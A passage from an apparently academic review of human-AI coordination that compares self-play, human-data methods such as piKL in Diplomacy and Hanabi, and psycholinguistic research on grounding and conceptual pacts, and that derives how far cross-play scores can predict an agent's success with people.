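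In a third game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or meet at a stag, which gave both of them 5. Hunting the stag alone earned nothing. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting, because partners were too unreliable early in training for hunting to be worthwhile. Agents that also trained on a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt, so the data helped them adopt the hunters' convention and score higher than they would have by collecting plants.

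All the partners in these experiments were artificial agents that had already settled on a convention. Carroll and colleagues object that people often make mistakes and may not follow any equilibrium. They therefore used human data only to model the partner, and did not require their own agent to behave like a person.

### Staying close to human play

With much more human data, an agent can learn what people tend to do in almost any situation and treat this as a default. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. It first uses behavioural cloning to learn a human-like policy, *τ*. When the agent plans its moves, it looks for a policy *π* that maximises

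*u*(*π*) − *λ* *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*),

where *u*(*π*) is the expected reward given how the other players behave. The second part is a penalty for departing from human play. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *π*(*a*) log[*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)] over all the available moves. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make.

If *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward from move *a*, the best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

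*τ*(*a*) exp[*Q*(*a*) / *λ*].

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 1 point more. With a penalty weight of *λ* = 10, the agent chooses B 11% of the time, much as people do. With *λ* = 1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with *λ* = 0.1, it almost always chooses B. If the two moves are worth the same, the agent chooses A 90% of the time whatever the weight. An agent with a small penalty weight can therefore correct human mistakes and still follow human habits when several choices are equally good, such as which side of the road to drive on.

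### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders at the same time, and one player's units can support another's. Only one player can win outright, but winning without help is very hard. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

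*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, as the theory of zero-sum games would suggest. The seven-player game is also zero-sum, but the theory's guarantee for self-play holds only for two players. One agent built on human data did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and one copy of DORA did badly when it played with six agents built on human data. DORA's success in the two-player version makes it less likely that it did badly because it couldn't handle the game's vast number of possible moves. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play had probably reached a way of playing incompatible with the human one.

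In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues added the penalty for departing from human play to DORA's training. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, plans as if other players might stick to human habits to varying degrees, but uses a very small penalty weight for most of its own moves. The researchers tested two versions against other AI agents, then in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. A player's score is a share of the total, so seven equal players would average 14.3%.

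| Agent | Use of human data | Score with AI agents | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 in training | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.1 in training | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Trained to play against an imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored twice as much as DORA with people, though DORA's score was still close to an equal share. Three expert players, who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The standard errors for the scores with people were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not show a clear difference between Diplodocus and BRBot.

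Starting with human data was not enough. Another agent, which began with networks trained on human games and then continued in unrestricted self-play, scored only 15% with the other AI agents and became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Diplodocus-High improved its play while continuing to predict human moves well.

In this case, scores with AI agents predicted scores with people well. But most earlier Diplomacy agents learned by imitating people, so a population of such agents may already follow many human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues mention an older self-play agent that did better among other self-play agents than among imitations of people. A test with machine partners can therefore favour different agents depending on how the partners learned to play.

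### Expert and non-expert partners in Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to Hanabi, using about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. For their method, piKL3, they began with a behavioural clone and used piKL with several penalty weights to produce stronger but still human-like versions of it. They then trained an agent to play well with these versions, adding a small penalty for departing from human play. During games, the agent also looked ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Their comparison agent learned only to score as highly as possible with the original clone.

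In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the comparison agent and one with a human expert. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players could not talk and did not know who their partner was, and teams that lost all their lives scored zero. The table gives the average scores but leaves out a separate row for two newcomers, who scored only with piKL3.

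| Participants | With a human expert | With the comparison agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents averaged more than the human experts did, but the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The experts' own results differed much more, averaging 23.14 with one another and 9.12 with beginners. Beginners' mistakes cannot account for all of that difference, since beginners did considerably better with the agents. Hu and colleagues explain that serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, learned from forums and discussion groups. These experts tend to play on other websites, so the agents' training data probably contained few of their games. Knowing how this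 community plays Hanabi was therefore more useful than knowing how people play it in general.

In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the comparison agent (*p* = 0.097), and got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the comparison agent (*p* = 0.058). Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. Both averages were higher than in the experts' single games with the agents, perhaps partly because the experts could get used to each agent.

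The study cannot show that human data are necessary, because both agents used them. Hu and colleagues note that most earlier methods that used no direct human data score around 16 with a similar behavioural clone, while their own agents score about 23. But they accept that the comparison is unfair, because their agents trained with models built from the same kind of data.

### The reply from the proxy view

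Supporters of machine testing can accept that human conventions are partly arbitrary and still doubt that human data are the best way to learn them, partly because such data are scarce. Hu and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs large amounts of data. A new task has no recorded games to learn from, though a popular card game may have hundreds of thousands. Carroll and colleagues had to collect their own records, and their small samples produced poor models in two of the five kitchens. Lerer and Peysakhovich needed far fewer observations, but their partners were consistent artificial agents in very simple games.

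Human data also cover only the people who produced them. The human experts in the Hanabi study understood one another easily, but the agents had seen too little of their style of play. An agent that has learned to coordinate with many kinds of machine partner might cope better with someone whose play is not in the data than one that has learned the habits of one website's users.

Imitation can also copy behaviour without the skill behind it. Behavioural clones often play worse than the average of the people they imitate, and some of Carroll and colleagues' models got stuck repeating the same action until the researchers added a rule to free them. An agent trained with a flawed model may also learn to exploit the model's flaws. In the Hanabi study, the clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself, while the comparison agent scored 23.19 with the clone. Hu and colleagues took the unusually high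 second score as a sign that the agent might have adapted too closely to an imperfect model.

The penalty for departing from human play partly answers this last objection, since it lets an agent improve on human skill while keeping human habits. It does less to make up for the gaps in the records. Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting the human-like policy to each player over repeated games, so that an agent could learn from its current partner as well as from people in general.

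## The view that conventions are made with each partner

On the third view, partners work out many of their conventions as they go along, so records of how people coordinated with other partners leave out much of what matters. The people in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study may have adjusted to the self-play agents in this way. A test misses such adjustments if one partner cannot respond to the other.

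The best evidence for this view comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. Since the 1960s, psychologists have watched pairs of people work out how to refer to things that have no agreed name, and have varied how much the partners can respond to each other.

### Common ground and grounding

A speaker who says "Nancy" or "the woman" usually has good evidence that the listener knows about her too. *Reference Diaries* (Clark and Marshall, 1978) examines what knowledge the two have to share. Knowing the same facts is not enough. Suppose Ana and Ben usually meet at a café that closed this week, and each heard the news separately. If Ana says "See you at the café", Ben cannot tell which café she means, because he doesn't know whether she has heard. If he learns that she has, he must still work out whether she knows that he has, and so on.

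This is the endless series in Lewis's definition of common knowledge, and nobody could check every step. In a 1981 chapter, *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge*, Clark and Marshall proposed that people infer the whole series from a single piece of evidence. The evidence might be that Ana and Ben saw the "closed" sign together, that Ana mentioned it to Ben, or that they live in a street where everyone knows. An agent could learn from human data what a whole street or country knows, but not what Ana told Ben this morning.

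Partners add to their common ground by trying to establish that each has understood what the other said, a process that Clark and Brennan (1991) call grounding in *Grounding in communication*. In one of their examples, Alan calls his feet "my dogs" while talking to Barbara. They have to reach the mutual belief that he means his feet, so Barbara gives him evidence that she is listening and following. How much evidence people need depends on their purpose. Someone who has to find a house will check the address more carefully than someone making small talk at a party.

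### How partners settle on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, recorded this process in eight pairs of Stanford students. The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 tangrams. One student, the matcher, had to put her figures in the same order as those of the other, the director. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time. The matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures.

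One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth trial, he called it "the ice skater". The table shows how the conversations changed overall.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Matcher accepted the first description at once | 18% | 84% |
| Matcher asked for more detail | 36% | 3% |
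| Matcher suggested a detail for the director to confirm | 37% | 2% |
| Matcher offered a different description | 10% | 0% |

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the change to a repeating cycle. The director proposes a description, *x*. The matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or just by letting the conversation continue. Otherwise, the director may correct a slip, either person may add a detail *y* to make *x* + *y*, or the matcher may replace *x* with a different description, *z*. They judge each new version in the same way until both accept one.

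In one case, the director said that a figure looked like a person carrying something, or like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and on the next trial he used her description instead of his own. A record of only the final label would not show that the matcher had invented it.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimise the work they do between them, which they call the principle of least collaborative effort. Earlier theories held that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will identify a thing. Under the collaborative principle, a director who is short of time, or doesn't know what the matcher will recognise, may offer a description he suspects is inadequate and let her help improve it, which would be a poor strategy if she couldn't reply.

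They also compared their account with one based only on information. As a trial goes on, fewer figures remain, so the director needs to say less to single one out. If this were the only reason descriptions got shorter, they should shorten equally steeply in every trial, but they shortened by 4.6 words per position on the first trial and only 0.4 on the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by the sixth trial the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted. However, descriptions on that trial averaged eight words, so they had little room to shorten steeply.

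All the matchers in this study could reply, so it cannot show how much their replies mattered. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which people shortened repeated descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder. Clark and Krych (2004) tested how feedback affects success by having a director tell a builder how to make Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the builder's workspace, and builders made many more errors when they had only recorded instructions. Directors who could see the workspace often changed a sentence halfway through when the builder nodded or held a block over the wrong spot.

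### Overhearers and new partners

If a pair's descriptions worked only because of what the words mean, anyone who heard the whole conversation should understand them as well as the partner did. Schober and Clark tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989) by having other people listen to a director and matcher and try to arrange the same figures. The overhearers could not speak, and even those who heard every word from the start made more mistakes than the matchers. Those who missed the first two rounds did worse still.

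Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, attribute the matchers' advantage to grounding. The director could adapt a description until the matcher understood it and then move on, even if an overhearer was still confused. But people outside a conversation generally do far better than chance at identifying what the speakers are describing, so most of these labels are not private codes like the one in Hanabi. "The ice skater" makes sense to an English speaker who sees the figure, even though a pair could equally have settled on "the ballerina".

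Brennan and Clark introduced the term conceptual pact for such agreements in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996). They argued that speakers choose words based partly on what they have agreed with a partner, not only on what would identify an object at that moment. For example, someone who has had to say "loafer" to distinguish one shoe from others tends to keep saying it when only one shoe is left and "shoe" would be enough. Speakers do not necessarily carry the pact over to a new partner.

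Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) showed this by changing the matcher. After six rounds with one partner, directors had cut their descriptions to a few words. When a new matcher who knew nothing of the earlier rounds took over, the directors went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. Errors were rare throughout, at about 2.3%. The directors evidently did not treat their short labels as names that anyone would know.

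A partner can also break a pact. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) had participants follow instructions from a speaker who worked with the researchers and always called an object by the same name, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either that speaker or a new speaker referred to the object by the old name or a different one, such as "the silver pipe". Participants found the object equally quickly with either speaker when they heard the old name, but they were slower to look at it when the original speaker used the different name than when the new speaker did.

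"The silver pipe" describes the object equally well in both cases, so the delay depends on who says it. Metzing and Brennan suggest that listeners expect a partner to keep to an agreed expression unless the partner means something different. The result for the old name gives less support to the idea of a pact, because the agreement helped just as much when the speaker had taken no part in it.

### A model with both communities and partners

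Partners still start with some shared knowledge. The students in the tangram experiments already spoke English and knew what an ice skater looks like. The philosopher Donald Davidson nevertheless took the emphasis on partners to an extreme. He accepted that people bring expectations about words to a conversation, but held that communication succeeds through the meanings they coordinate on during it, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a language".

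In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) seek a position between Davidson's and the opposite extreme. Many computer models of how a community comes to share a language give each agent a single set of word meanings to use with everyone. These models cannot explain why directors lengthen their descriptions for a new matcher. But accounts of conversation usually leave out how a pact between two people could become part of a language.

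Their model, called CHAI, has two levels. A person has beliefs about what words tend to mean in a community, and separate beliefs about what they mean to each partner. Before two people have spoken, the beliefs about the community supply the expectations about the partner. What happens between them then changes both. Write *C* for the meanings common in the community, *m* for one partner's meanings and *D* for what the partner has done so far. By Bayes' rule,

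P(*m*, *C* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *m*) P(*m* | *C*) P(*C*).

A combination of *m*, a description of the partner, and *C*, a description of the community, is more credible if *C* seemed likely beforehand, if a community like *C* would often contain a partner like *m*, and if such a partner would often behave as this one did.

Suppose Ana calls figure 1 "the skater", but a listener might think she means figure 2. She thinks it equally likely that 80% of people would understand her or that only 20% would, so at first she gives Ben a 50% chance of understanding. She also assumes that people mistakenly pick the figure they don't have in mind 10% of the time.

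Ben picks figure 1. The probability that he understands "the skater" as Ana does is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

She also learns something about everybody else from his choice. If 80% of people share her meaning, the chance of seeing a correct choice was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If only 20% do, it was 0.26. Since she thought the two communities equally likely, she now gives the 80% community a probability of 0.74. A stranger's chance of sharing her meaning rises to 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64.

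| What Ana has seen | Chance that Ben shares her meaning | Chance that a stranger does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Ben is right once | 90% | 64% |
| Ben is right twice | 99% | 68% |
| Ben and Cleo are each right once | 94% | 73% |

Ana learns more about strangers from a success with Cleo than from a second success with Ben. Ben cannot raise her confidence in strangers above 68%, however often he is right, because he is only one member of the community.

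The model also includes a rule for choosing words, which explains why descriptions shorten. To refer to object *o*, a speaker favours the expression *u* with the highest value of

(1 − *w*) log P(*o* | *u*) − *w* cost(*u*),

where P(*o* | *u*) is the chance that the listener picks the right object, longer expressions cost more, and *w* sets how much the cost counts. For simplicity, suppose a long description always works, so that its logarithm is 0, and ignore slips by the listener. "The skater" scores −0.69 on this part of the formula when Ana gives it a 50% chance, and −0.11 at 90%. Once the saving in words outweighs the difference, she switches to the short label. With a stranger the figure is −0.44, which may be enough to make her use the long description again.

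Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues in which people gradually began to treat their conventions as shared by the whole group. Groups of eight played a game like Pictionary, with each member playing several rounds with every other member in turn. After the first few changes of partner, people went back to detailed drawings, as the directors had gone back to long descriptions. With later partners, their first drawings began to resemble the ones they had settled on with earlier partners. There were only four groups, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with changing partners, in which people also gradually carried their conventions over to strangers.

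### Conventions for things the partners have not discussed

In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a pact extends beyond the object for which the partners made it. They used tangrams grouped into sets of three similar figures. In each of 151 pairs, the two people first described 20 figures independently. They then played a referential game with ten other figures, one from each set. Five of these were targets in all five blocks of the game, and the other five were targets only once. Finally, the partners described the original 20 figures for each other, without feedback.

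After the game, partners described other figures from the same set more similarly than before, even though they had never discussed them together. Partners who had agreed to call one figure a man, for example, might both see a man in a similar figure. The effect was stronger the more the figures looked alike. Ji and colleagues conclude that partners had come to see the figures more similarly, rather than just attaching names to them.

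The change was small, about 0.03 on a measure of similarity where identical descriptions score 1. It also appeared for sets whose figure had been the target only once. Repeated practice probably made the change larger (an estimated 94% probability), but the range of plausible values for this effect just included zero. Because nobody changed partners, the experiment cannot show whether people would have described the new figures differently to a stranger.

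### Priming and memory as an alternative

People might also converge without keeping track of what their partner knows. Hearing a word makes it easier to recall, so a listener is more likely to use it when they next speak. Psychologists call this priming. In their 2004 theory of interactive alignment, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argue that priming affects sounds, words and grammar, and that convergence on one of these encourages convergence on the others. In their account, partners usually end up with a similar understanding of the situation as a by-product, and need to reason about each other's minds mainly when something goes wrong.

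The idea goes back to *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (Garrod and Anderson, 1987), a study of pairs of people playing a computer maze game. The players had to tell each other where they were, and partners tended to adopt the same way of describing positions, often without discussing it. Garrod and Anderson started from Lewis's account of convention but proposed a simple rule that could produce the same result: each player speaks the way they have just understood their partner to be speaking.

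Boaz Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues raised a different challenge in 2000. They had a director ask a listener to move objects on a set of shelves, some of which were hidden from the director. When the director could see two candles and asked for "the small candle", the listener should have chosen the smaller of the two. But listeners often looked first at an even smaller candle that the director could not see, and sometimes reached for it. Keysar and his colleagues concluded that people start from their own perspective and use common ground only to catch mistakes.

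Later experiments called this into question. Studies published in 2002 and 2003 detected effects of common ground from the earliest moments of comprehension, as Barr and colleagues (2025) note in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*. In a more recent view, listeners combine several kinds of information at once, without starting from either their own perspective or the shared one. Barr and colleagues still call the role of common ground in real-time comprehension controversial.

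The evidence on pacts is also mixed. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, combined the results of ten experiments in which listeners heard a speaker keep or abandon an established expression. The experiments consistently showed three effects. Listeners were generally quicker with an established expression, and quicker still if it came from the person who had used it before. They also coped better with a new expression if it came from a new speaker, as Metzing and Brennan had found. But the effects differed in size and timing, and common ground accounted for only a minor part of the pattern.

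Priming alone does not easily explain why directors go back to long descriptions with a new matcher. The short label is still fresh in the director's memory, so priming should lead the director to keep using it. A fuller account based on memory can explain the change. If a partner's face or voice helps a speaker recall what the two have said together, the speaker will remember a pact more easily with that partner than with a stranger, and will seem to be tracking common ground without reasoning about it.

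Supporters of partner tracking reply that it need not involve much reasoning either. Galati and Brennan (2010) had people tell the story of a cartoon three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Speakers left out more when retelling it to someone who had already heard it than when telling it to someone new, although they had practised the story in both cases. Galati and Brennan suggest that a speaker can do this with a "one-bit" model of the listener, which records only whether that person has heard the story before. A memory cue and a one-bit model are hard to tell apart in experiments like these, since speakers could use either to adjust to a partner imperfectly and with little effort.

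### Predictions for a machine partner

On the grounding account, an agent must help reach agreement by noticing when it has not understood, asking a useful question, switching to a better description when the person offers one, and then keeping to it. Otherwise the person has to do more of the work, and descriptions will stay long or errors will persist. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* applies the same account to people who communicate by computer. For example, two friends arranging dinner by email may not treat the plan as settled until one has replied, and may telephone if no reply comes.

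Two machines could get a high score in a referential game without doing any of this, because copies of one model may interpret an ambiguous figure the same way from the start and have no misunderstanding to repair. The rules of the game also affect how much opportunity there is to see whether an agent can repair one. Jones and colleagues used a game in which the matcher could not question a description, while Zeng and colleagues gave more opportunity by letting both partners write as many messages as they wished.

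Zeng and colleagues also doubt that language models can learn to form pacts from text, because text mainly records meanings that a whole community already shares. Their argument is a problem both for the view that human data are the solution and for the view that machine partners are a usable proxy. The argument is not conclusive, though, because written records also include conversations in which people settle on a description together.

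CHAI gives more weight to what the agent knows beforehand. An agent with good expectations about English speakers should do well in the first round even if it cannot learn during the conversation. It should then fall behind an agent that can, especially with people who use words unusually. Practice with machines could help if the machines differ from one another in roughly the ways that people do. Like Ana after many rounds with Ben, an agent that has practised only with copies of one partner is certain about that partner but has learned little about anyone else. The person learns too, so a chatbot that fails to understand a label should make its user more cautious with the next chatbot.

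If convergence comes mostly from priming, an agent that tends to reuse its partner's recent words should converge with a person without representing what that person knows. A test with another machine would then be informative as long as both machines reuse words as people do. The egocentric account of Keysar and his co-authors implies that people will sometimes rely on things the agent cannot see, so the agent needs a way to point this out.

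Lexical overlap should rise under all of these accounts, so measuring it cannot show which is correct. They differ over what happens when an agent repeats a label its partner has not yet understood. Interactive alignment implies that shared wording should usually bring shared understanding. On the grounding account, repeating the label achieves little until the partner has accepted it, so two partners could use more and more of the same words and still pick the wrong figures.

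## What a cross-play score can logically imply about human partners

A simple model illustrates how weakly an agent's cross-play score can be related to how well the agent coordinates with people. The model treats a convention as a single choice and ignores differences in skill.

Suppose a task has five workable conventions. Each training run of a method produces an agent that follows one of them, and *p*(*c*) is the probability that it follows convention *c*. A randomly chosen person follows convention *c* with probability *q*(*c*). A pair scores 1 if their conventions match and 0 otherwise. The average scores are then:

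- XP = Σ *p*(*c*)² for two separately trained agents;
- HH = Σ *q*(*c*)² for two people;
- HX = Σ *p*(*c*) *q*(*c*) for an agent and a person.

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) also treats a training method as a distribution over the policies it might produce. It distinguishes cross-play within one method from cross-play between methods. HX has the same form as cross-play between methods, except that people replace one of the methods.

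The table compares four methods when everyone follows convention 2, so that HH = 1.

| Method | Convention its agents follow | XP | HX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always convention 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Each of the five equally often | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | Convention 2 half the time, otherwise one of the other four at random | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| D | Always convention 2 | 1 | 1 |

A team that relied on cross-play would prefer A to B, but with people A always fails and B succeeds one time in five. A and D have the same perfect cross-play score, although A never succeeds with people and D always does. Similarly, in Schelling's coin puzzle, agents that always say "tails" agree with each other as often as agents that always say "heads", but they would have matched only 14% of his respondents.

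Method B scores 0.2 with people whatever they do, because one in five of its agents will match any given person. Hu and colleagues argue that when conventions differ only in their labels and the labels carry no information, any method, like Method B, has to choose all the relabelled versions of a policy equally often.

### What a low score rules out

Cross-play does set an upper limit on HX in this model. For any number *t*, the sum Σ [*p*(*c*) − *t* *q*(*c*)]² cannot be negative, because it adds up squares. Multiplying it out gives

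XP − 2*t* HX + *t*² HH ≥ 0.

Setting *t* = HX / HH turns this into XP − HX² / HH ≥ 0, and therefore

HX ≤ √(XP × HH).

This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since HH is at most 1, a method's average score with people cannot exceed the square root of its cross-play score. For example, a method with a cross-play score of 0.04 can average at most 0.2 with people. This supports a version of Hu and colleagues' claim that a method needs high cross-play performance to do well with unfamiliar people.

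The limit is fairly loose, though. A method with a cross-play score of 0.25 can still score up to 0.5 with people, and one with a cross-play score of 0.5 can score up to 0.71. Method C scores 0.5 with people, and its limit is 0.56. Half its agents follow the human convention, while the others are scattered and seldom match anyone. A high cross-play score raises the limit but doesn't guarantee a high score with people. Method A could score up to 1 with people but scores 0.

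The limit is lower when people disagree among themselves. If 80% of people follow convention 2 and 20% follow convention 1, HH is 0.68 and the limit for method D is 0.82. D scores 0.8, higher than people score with each other, because it always follows the majority's convention.

All of this concerns a method's average, but a single agent can do much better by chance. For example, one in five of method B's agents follows convention 2 and succeeds with everyone. Similarly, in Ma and colleagues' hint-guess study, a method with a low cross-play average produced one group of agents that did well with people.

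A team that selects agents by cross-play score may even discard the ones that work with people. Suppose 80% of a method's agents follow convention 1 and 20% follow convention 2, the one all the people in the table above follow. When paired with others from the same method, convention 1 agents average 0.8 and convention 2 agents average 0.2. Keeping only the high scorers would remove every agent that works with people.

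A small number of training runs can also give a misleading score. Method B's true average cross-play score is 0.2, but if a team trains only three agents with it, there is a 48% chance that all three follow different conventions and the measured score is 0, and a 4% chance that all three agree and the score is 1. Wolski and colleagues observed that real cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a test needs enough training runs to capture all the clusters.

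### Tasks that need different roles

The limit holds because partners in the model succeed by making the same choice, but some tasks require different choices. Suppose two partners score 1 if one leads and the other follows, and 0 otherwise. If a method's agents all lead and people all follow, XP and HH are both 0, but HX is 1. The inequality would wrongly put HX at 0. Its proof relies on XP − 2 HX + HH being a sum of squares, which can't be negative, but here it equals −2.

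Copies of a language model often have trouble dividing up roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) paired copies of the same model in various simple games. The copies tended to converge on the best result when it required both to choose the same action, but they were more likely to duplicate each other's choice when it required different actions. Knowing they were identical didn't give either copy a reason to be the one that chose differently.

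*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports the same problem in Overcooked. Identical agents that acted only on what they observed chose the same station, and none prepared the ingredients it needed. These agents might do better with a person who noticed where they were going and took the other job, or just as badly if people tend to head for that station too.

The limit applies again if the partners can be told apart, for example by who moves first. They can then follow the convention "the first player leads" or "the second player leads", and they succeed if both follow the same one, so leading and following is again a matching problem.

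### Partners that adapt

In the model so far, each pair gets only one attempt. Suppose instead that an agent and a person play several rounds and see each other's choices. The agent starts with convention 1 and the person with convention 2, so they fail in the first round. Before each new round, each either keeps their own convention or copies the one their partner just used.

| | Person keeps | Person copies |
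|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps** | They never match | They match from round 2 |
| **Agent copies** | They match from round 2 | They swap conventions every round and never match |

The first-round score is always 0, but the last-round score can be 0 or 1, depending on whether exactly one partner gives way.

Cross-play may not show whether an agent would adapt to a partner who uses a different convention. Method A's agents all start with convention 1, so they never need to adjust to each other. A version of A that keeps its convention and a version that copies its partner would both score 1 in every round of cross-play. With a person who keeps to convention 2, the version that keeps its convention would fail every time, while the copying version would succeed from round 2 and average 0.9 over ten rounds. Method C, if its agents never adapt, would average 0.5 in every round with that person,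 which is higher than the copying version of A in the first round and lower in all the others.

Agents that do disagree in cross-play run into the problem of roles. Treutlein and colleagues analyse this in their game with two identical levers. If two agents pull different levers in the first round, and each then repeats its choice with probability *s*, they match in the second round with probability

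2*s*(1 − *s*).

Suppose two agents are trying to choose the same one of two options and have just failed to match. If each independently repeats its last choice with the same probability, their chance of matching on the next try is at most 0.5. If both always repeat or both always switch, they are certain to miss again. But an agent that always repeats would immediately match a person who switches, so its failure with a similar agent would be little evidence of how it would do with that person.

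How people adapt depends partly on what they expect from their partners. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, derived optimal strategies for repeated coordination games in which players are unsure how their partners will respond. In some of their examples, players use earlier rounds as precedents to reach and maintain agreement. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence that real players learn optimally when the task makes few mental demands and they have limited information. Complexity and irrelevant information could both interfere with learning, and players did not necessarily find the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

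Some agents hardly adapt at all. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a game that rewards two players for making the same choice, but rewards each player more for a different option. GPT-4 did well with a partner that always chose football, the option that gave GPT-4 more points. It did badly with partners that often chose the other option, apparently because it kept choosing football. To coordinate with such an agent, a person would have to do all the adapting.

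### How far agents and people overlap

For partners who meet once and need to match, setting *t* = 1 in the earlier expression gives an exact formula for the score with people:

HX = ½ (XP + HH) − ½ Σ [*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)]².

Researchers can measure XP with agents alone and HH with people alone, but to find the last term, they have to compare what agents do with what people do. The last term accounts for the whole difference between methods A and D, which have the same XP and face the same people.

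The model doesn't specify how large this term is in practice or why it might be small. Agents and people might make the same choices because one option stands out in the task, like the unequal lever in Hu and colleagues' game, or because the agents learned from human data. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people.

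*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on overlap. It tested more than 20 language models on multiple-choice puzzles that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. It measured agreement by the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. For people this is the same as HH, and for models it works like XP.

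One puzzle offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When people had to guess what a partner would choose, most said Florida, and two people would agree about 55% of the time. The models tended to pick whichever option was listed first. When told to pick the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and agreed with each other 95% of the time.

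The inequality alone allows these models to match people up to 73% of the time. But for two people to agree 55% of the time, about two-thirds or more must have chosen the most popular answer, Florida, so a model that answers "Ontario" could match at most about a third of them. The models agreed with each other much more often than people did, but on an answer most people did not choose.

Other puzzles suggest why people and models choose differently. When people guessed which year a partner would pick from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most chose 2000, while models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B sometimes produced a long argument and then picked the first item in a randomly ordered list.

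Instructions could bring the models' answers closer to people's, but not on every puzzle. When Aharon and colleagues told models to consider what people in Nottingham would like to do, the models nearly always chose Saturday night from a list of five times in the week. That was also the most popular answer among people trying to coordinate. The same kind of instruction did not lead the models to choose Florida on another puzzle.

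The researchers also combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. When told to coordinate, the combined group agreed less than people alone in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both cities and four versions of the prompt. If the group is half people and half models, only about half of random pairs contain one of each, so the combined index mixes HX with XP and HH.

Researchers cannot learn which conventions a model will follow by asking it what seems natural. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents chose inconsistently between strategies, yet each justified its own choice as the one natural convention. Agents with a stable idea of what was natural should have done better when told that their partner was an identical copy, but these agents did worse.

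## Whether machine and human partners rank agents alike

Several studies have tested the same agents with machine partners and with people, which makes it possible to compare the two rankings.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* methods without ties, it equals

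1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. With five methods, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, and swapping the first and last lowers it to −0.60.

### Five methods in two kitchens

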